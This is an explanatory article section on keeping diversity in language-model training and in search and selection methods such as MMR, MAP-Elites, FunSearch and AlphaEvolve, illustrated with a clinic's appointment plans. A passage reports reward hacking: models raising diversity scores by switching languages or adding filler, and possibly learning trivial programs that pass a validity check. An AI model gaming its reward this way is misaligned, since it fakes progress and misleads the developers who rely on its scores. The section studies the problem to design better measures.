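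According to Sinha and colleagues, GFlowNet methods usually need extra networks or learned constants. In their puzzle tests, FlowRL, which adapts GFlowNets to reinforcement learning, was at best slightly better than GRPO and sometimes worse. In a simple grid, it concentrated on one of several equally good regions. Sinha and colleagues developed a competing method, and their tests provide little evidence about GFlowNets trained in other ways.

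### How models exploit diversity scores

A diversity score is a proxy, so a model can raise it without proposing another approach, most easily by changing the wording. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same request. On mathematics, the model learned to write in other languages or add remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy with one attempt fell to 22.5 percent, below the 23.4 percent of ordinary GRPO. On general requests, the 8B model gave 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49, although its quality scores were similar.

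A model can also add weak plans just because they are different. Under the clinic's additive objective, a plan with a score of 0.10 and a distance of 0.9 from the reminders beats a second reminder once *w* exceeds 0.75. Multiplying quality by diversity does not rule this out. If four reminders share a group with an unusual plan that scores only 0.20, DARLING's formula gives the unusual plan 0.20 and each reminder only 0.175, because the reminders are so common in the group.

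*GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, instead multiplies the *advantage*, the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the group average. The poor plan is 0.40 below the average of 0.60, and multiplying by a positive number keeps its advantage negative. But training would also make a transport plan at 0.65 less likely if the other four answers were reminders at 0.70, because the plan would be 0.04 below the group average of 0.69.

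A quality threshold can separate the two cases. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when an answer meets a quality threshold set for that request. A threshold of 0.60 would exclude the filler and let the transport plan receive its diversity reward. The method also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. It measures diversity by an answer's distance to the closest other answer instead of its average distance to all the others. In a set with two near-identical reminders and two near-identical transport plans, each plan is 0.1 from its closest neighbor but 0.63 from the others on average. Using the average would therefore give duplicates a high reward as long as the set also contained something else.

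An objective that rewards variety across categories can reward plans that don't differ in the way that matters, even if nobody is trying to exploit the categories. For example, a classifier that sorts plans by approach would count text reminders and same-day booking by text as diverse, although both depend on the same phone numbers.

Recent results depend heavily on how diversity is measured. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct solutions from Qwen2.5 models on three diversity measures. EAD counts varied word sequences, Emb-Div uses embeddings, and the third is called Div-Eq. The table gives one set of results for AMC mathematics competition problems. "Unlikeliness" is a form of GRPO that gives higher rewards for answers the model rarely produces.

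| Training | Div-Eq | EAD | Emb-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| GRPO | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.042 |
| Unlikeliness | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.133 |
| R1-Zero-Div | 1.000 | 0.252 | 0.074 |

A different method scores best on each measure. R1-Zero-Div has a perfect score on the first and the lowest score on the second. GRPO reduced diversity on all three, so the results are more consistent about the loss of diversity than about which method best corrects it.

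### Counting only answers that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that gives no credit to answers below a quality standard. They call it *effective semantic diversity*:

diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers requested

If a model returns two reminders, one workable transport plan and two plans that could not work, it scores 0.4 because its five answers contain two different valid approaches. Only valid approaches count, so adding invalid answers can't raise the score.

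The experiments used open-ended programming tasks to avoid relying on an AI judge. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. Stories have no such test, so a language model judged their quality and similarity.

This measure changes the comparison between base models and models trained on human preferences. The trained models often looked less diverse on ordinary measures, and their valid programs were more alike. But many more of their programs were valid, so they produced more different valid programs in the same number of attempts. Suppose a base model writes 20 valid programs out of 100, 15 of them distinct, and a trained model writes 90, 30 of them distinct. The trained model has twice the effective diversity, even though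 its valid programs repeat more often. Effective diversity is the relevant measure for someone who can easily discard failures.

Shypula and colleagues also give a version that compares pairs of programs, but it counts a valid and an invalid program as different. Ten copies of one valid program score 0, while replacing five of them with broken programs raises the score to 25 out of 45 pairs, or 0.56. Their formula for stories avoids this by multiplying the quality of both answers, so a worthless answer adds nothing. The standard for validity is also low, since programs that ignore the input and return 1, 2 or 3 would all count as valid and different. That may be harmless when evaluating models that were not trained on the measure, but a model trained on it could learn to write such programs.

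### Checking a measure against human judgment

A developer can test a diversity measure by asking people whether pairs of answers differ in a way that would matter to a user. The sample should include pairs that express one idea in different words and pairs that express different ideas in similar words, because a measure that compares only wording will score both kinds incorrectly. The raters should not see the measure's scores, and at least some of the people rating the clinic's plans should know how clinics work.

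People need to check the classifier's decisions on fresh pairs from the trained model, as well as on a sample before training. DARLING's training on general requests used 10,000 requests with eight answers each, which gives 28 pairs per request and 280,000 pairs in total. If every pair were a rewording and the classifier wrongly accepted 10 percent as different, it would reward 28,000 false differences. Training would then make the rewordings that the classifier wrongly accepts more common, so its error rate on the new answers could be much higher than on the original sample.

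Keeping one measure of diversity out of training also helps. If the diversity score used in training rises but separate human ratings of diversity do not, the model has probably learned to raise the score without giving more varied answers. A developer can also have people rate the quality of unusual answers separately from common ones, since an overall average could stay high even if most of the new approaches were filler.

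## Selection and search rules that keep different approaches

A clinic that uses another company's model can't change the training objective, but it can change how it chooses among the model's proposals. Suppose the model returns five plans with these forecasts:

| Plan | Item score |
|---|---|
| Text reminder | 0.70 |
| Email reminder | 0.69 |
| Phone reminder | 0.68 |
| Free transport | 0.65 |
| Same-day booking | 0.60 |

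The three highest-scoring plans are all reminders, with a mean score of 0.69. The best plans from each of the three approaches score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.65. The mixed list's mean is therefore 0.04 lower, so its plans prevent, on average, four fewer of every hundred appointments that patients would otherwise miss.

Whether the mixed list is worth its 0.04 lower average score depends on how the clinic uses it. If the clinic will run only one plan, both lists offer the text reminder at 0.70, and the mixed list adds two alternatives that use different approaches. If it will try all three plans and keep the most successful, the mixed list is better. With the earlier assumptions (a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.9 between reminders and none between approaches), the expected score of the best plan is 0.745 for the mixed list and 0.718 for three reminders. But if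 the clinic will run all three plans permanently, each for a third of its patients, the mixed list is worse by 0.04.

### Three rules for a finished list

The simplest rule is a quota of one plan per approach. The clinic groups the plans by approach, takes the highest-scoring plan in each group, and keeps the top three of these, which here are the text reminder, transport and same-day booking. Like the entropy, the result depends on the clinic's list of approaches. The rule also ignores how far an approach's score is behind the others, so same-day booking would still be chosen if it scored only 0.10.

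*Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) uses a measure of similarity instead of labels. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, describe a reporter who searches for airline disasters and gets more than 30 documents in a row about the same crash. All are relevant, but each adds less than the one before. MMR fills the list one place at a time, and each time it picks the item with the highest value of

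λ · (item score) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to the closest item already chosen)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary ranking by score, and at λ = 0 only difference counts. Suppose two reminders have a similarity of 0.9, and plans with different approaches have a similarity of 0.1. At λ = 0.7, the text reminder takes first place, and the other plans then have these values:

| Plan | Value for second place | Value for third place |
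|---|---|---|
| Email reminder | 0.483 − 0.27 = 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Phone reminder | 0.476 − 0.27 = 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Free transport | 0.455 − 0.03 = 0.425 | already chosen |
| Same-day booking | 0.420 − 0.03 = 0.390 | 0.390 |

MMR selects the same list as the quota, but it would replace same-day booking with the email reminder if booking scored less than about 0.35. With λ between about 0.90 and 0.96, the list contains two reminders and transport, and above that it contains only reminders. If embeddings put the similarity between different approaches at 0.7, the email reminder narrowly beats same-day booking for third place even at λ = 0.7.

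Goldstein and Carbonell recommend starting with a low λ, such as 0.3, to see what is available, and then searching again with a higher one. In a pilot with five students, four chose MMR over ordinary ranking for their final search. One said he would use MMR to find a topic and ordinary ranking to collect closely related items about it. The clinic's manager could similarly choose an approach from a varied list and then ask for five versions of it.

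*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell, 1998) reports no significant difference in the share of relevant sentences between summaries made with λ at 1, 0.7 and 0.3, where a lower λ gives more weight to variety. The comparison covered only 18 or 23 articles, depending on how strictly the assessors defined relevance, so it could have missed a small loss of relevance.

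A third rule sets a minimum score and then selects for difference:

1. Remove every plan below the minimum.
2. Choose the plan with the highest score.
3. Add the plan whose closest match among the chosen plans is least similar to it, and use the score to break ties.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is full.

With a minimum of 0.60, this again gives the text reminder, transport and same-day booking. With a minimum of 0.62, booking drops out and the email reminder takes its place. The rule suits a clinic that can say what "good enough" means but cannot say how much score it would give up for variety. Its weakness is that scores above the minimum only break ties, so a plan at 0.61 can displace one at 0.69 by being slightly more unusual. (The novelty filter in the August study of research agents worked the other way round, with a minimum for surprise followed by selection on score.)

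None of these rules can add an approach that is missing from the list. They also use the scores without adjusting them, which puts untuned plans at a disadvantage.

### Searching for the best plan of each kind

Ordinary hill-climbing revises whatever scores best, so it can get stuck when the route to a better solution passes through worse ones. *Novelty search* deals with this by selecting solutions that behave differently from those already found, regardless of score, and it stops when one happens to be good enough. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that novelty search can beat score-driven search on such problems but works poorly when solutions can differ in very many ways. Without a record of earlier solutions, it can also cycle between the same few regions.

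A later version has each solution compete on score only with its 15 nearest neighbors. In the clinic example, a new transport plan would compete mainly with other transport plans. This is the basic idea of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds at once.

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, does this with a simple archive:

1. The user chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a *cell*.
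2. The program generates some random solutions, scores them, and puts each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
4. It scores the copy and works out which cell it belongs in, which may not be its parent's.
5. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise, it discards the copy.
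6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until time runs out, then returns the whole archive.

Suppose the clinic has one cell for plans that help patients remember and one for plans that help them travel. The first holds the text reminder at 0.70, and the second holds an early transport plan at 0.45. A revised transport plan that scores 0.52 replaces the early one, even though the reminder scores much higher. The program discards a new reminder that scores 0.69 because it doesn't beat the existing one. Transport also gets half of all revisions, because the program picks cells at random rather than by score.

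Keeping weaker kinds of solution can help to find the best one overall. Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether objects appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The cells grouped networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites found a better top network than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The ancestors of four good networks often came from distant parts of the archive, so networks of one kind had led to good networks of another. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments.

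### Separate populations

Another way to protect an approach that scores poorly at first is to keep groups of solutions apart. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites short programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch divides the programs into "islands". Each prompt shows the model two programs from one island, and the new program joins the same island. Most of the time, an island's programs are not used on the other islands, whereas the agents in the jailbreak test could all read one leaderboard.

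The separation is temporary. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. If the clinic had four islands whose best plans were the text reminder, the email reminder, transport and same-day booking, the first reset would delete the last two, which score lowest, and leave four islands of reminders. Islands therefore give an approach time to improve but don't guarantee that it survives. This suits FunSearch, which aims to find one excellent program.

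FunSearch also groups programs within an island by their scores on each test input. Two programs with the same average score can land in different groups if they do well on different inputs. On a mathematical puzzle called the cap set problem, the system found a larger solution in eight dimensions than any previously known, but only 4 of 140 runs reached it.

Its successor AlphaEvolve combines islands with an archive inspired by MAP-Elites. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied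 examples to work from.

A result like this doesn't show how much the archive contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested that more directly by running one open-source system with three selection rules. The first kept the highest-scoring programs regardless of kind, the second used MAP-Elites with a regular grid, and the third used MAP-Elites with cells formed around a fixed set of points. The paper calls MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve's results, and the third rule had the best average score.

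*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a more recent system that uses the same kind of archive. A language model first writes several solutions, with instructions to make each one different from the earlier ones, and the archive accepts weak solutions if they are distinct. A small, cheap model then makes about 90 percent of the revisions. It often produces near-copies, but these fall into occupied cells, and the archive discards them unless they score higher than the solutions already there. Periodically, the system gives a larger model good solutions from widely separated cells and prompts it to propose one unlike any of them.

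LEVI had the best score on six of seven computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions. It spent $12.50 on one problem and $4.50 on each of the others, while the published runs of competing systems had budgets of $15 to $30. But those runs differed from LEVI's in their models as well as their archives, so the comparison does not show that diversity alone caused the advantage.

### Who chooses the cells

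In MAP-Elites, the user decides which differences count. Many systems that write programs use features that are easy to compute. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine formulas, sorts programs by length and by how many edits separate them from other programs. Two programs can differ in both respects and still use the same idea.

If the clinic sorted its plans by length, three reminders of different lengths would fill the short, medium and long cells. A medium-length transport plan scoring 0.65 would lose its place to a medium-length reminder scoring 0.68, so the archive would look full and varied but contain only reminders.

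The number of cells also matters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts designs by the amount of information an agent receives and the complexity of its reward. Its 30 candidates per run typically fill 15 to 20 cells, an average of 1.5 to 2 candidates per filled cell. Few designs therefore have to outperform another of the same kind, and the archive gives little evidence of how good each kind could become. With too few cells, however, different workable approaches compete for the same one. An empty cell does not show that no solution exists, since the search may have missed one.

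Tanveer distinguishes features of the program itself, such as its length or number of loops, from features of its results, such as its running time or its score on each test case. Results can be more useful for the clinic, which could sort plans by how much they help patients who forget and how much they help patients who live far away. Text and email reminders would probably have similar results, and transport would have different ones, however the plans were worded. The clinic would need results for each group of patients, which take more work to collect than a word count.

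A language model can also judge what is new, but this doesn't guarantee a wider range of approaches. *QD-Rec* (2026) uses a model to compare each new entry with its closest matches in the archive. The number of entries kept growing, but the average distance between them changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that the model was admitting distinct ideas from within the region the archive already covered. Average distance can miss real additions, but a growing archive doesn't by itself show that the search is reaching new approaches.

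### Does evolutionary search give up too early?

In their preliminary development notes, Wen and colleagues argue against using this kind of search for research. They accept that it can maintain diversity by giving extra weight to neglected directions, but object that it judges each idea only by its final score and ignores training logs and other signs of what went wrong. If a method fails because its updates grow out of control during training, the search may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the logs could correct a setting and try again.

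A search that keeps only the top scores would drop the transport plan whose van came at the wrong hour. MAP-Elites would keep it if no other plan occupied its cell, but wouldn't identify the hour as the fault. If the plan had 20 details and the search changed one at random each time, it would need 20 attempts on average to change the hour at all. Someone who read the drivers' notes could correct the hour at once. The problem is worse when a program crashes, because FunSearch discards programs that don't run or that return invalid results.

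Some evolutionary systems use more than a program's score. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include the results of running the program. LEVI passes error messages to the model while the model writes the first set of solutions. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) has a separate model for fixing faulty code, and the one in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) stores a summary and ideas for improvement with each program. A system can use an archive to select which approaches to keep and an agent to investigate why one failed.

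Search can also make progress when the model receives little feedback beyond the score. Si and colleagues gave their models earlier ideas with the rewards they had earned. At first, half of each new batch combined the strengths of successful ideas, and the other half had to differ completely from a sample of earlier ones. Later batches had a smaller share of these different ideas. The search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0 to 69.4 percent and cut the training time on the text problem from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. On the text problem, it also clearly beat independent sampling with the same number of ideas. That comparison shows that feedback helped, but it doesn't test whether logs would have helped more.

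Most of the models in that study stopped improving early. The 69.4 percent came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which found a simpler training rule by the second round and then spent the remaining rounds on variants of it. *PACEvolve* (2026) identifies the same problem in evolutionary agents that build on their own history, and addresses it by making the search backtrack when progress stalls.

Reading logs doesn't prevent this narrowing either. The undirected agents in the weak-to-strong study could inspect their own experiments but still converged on a few method families.
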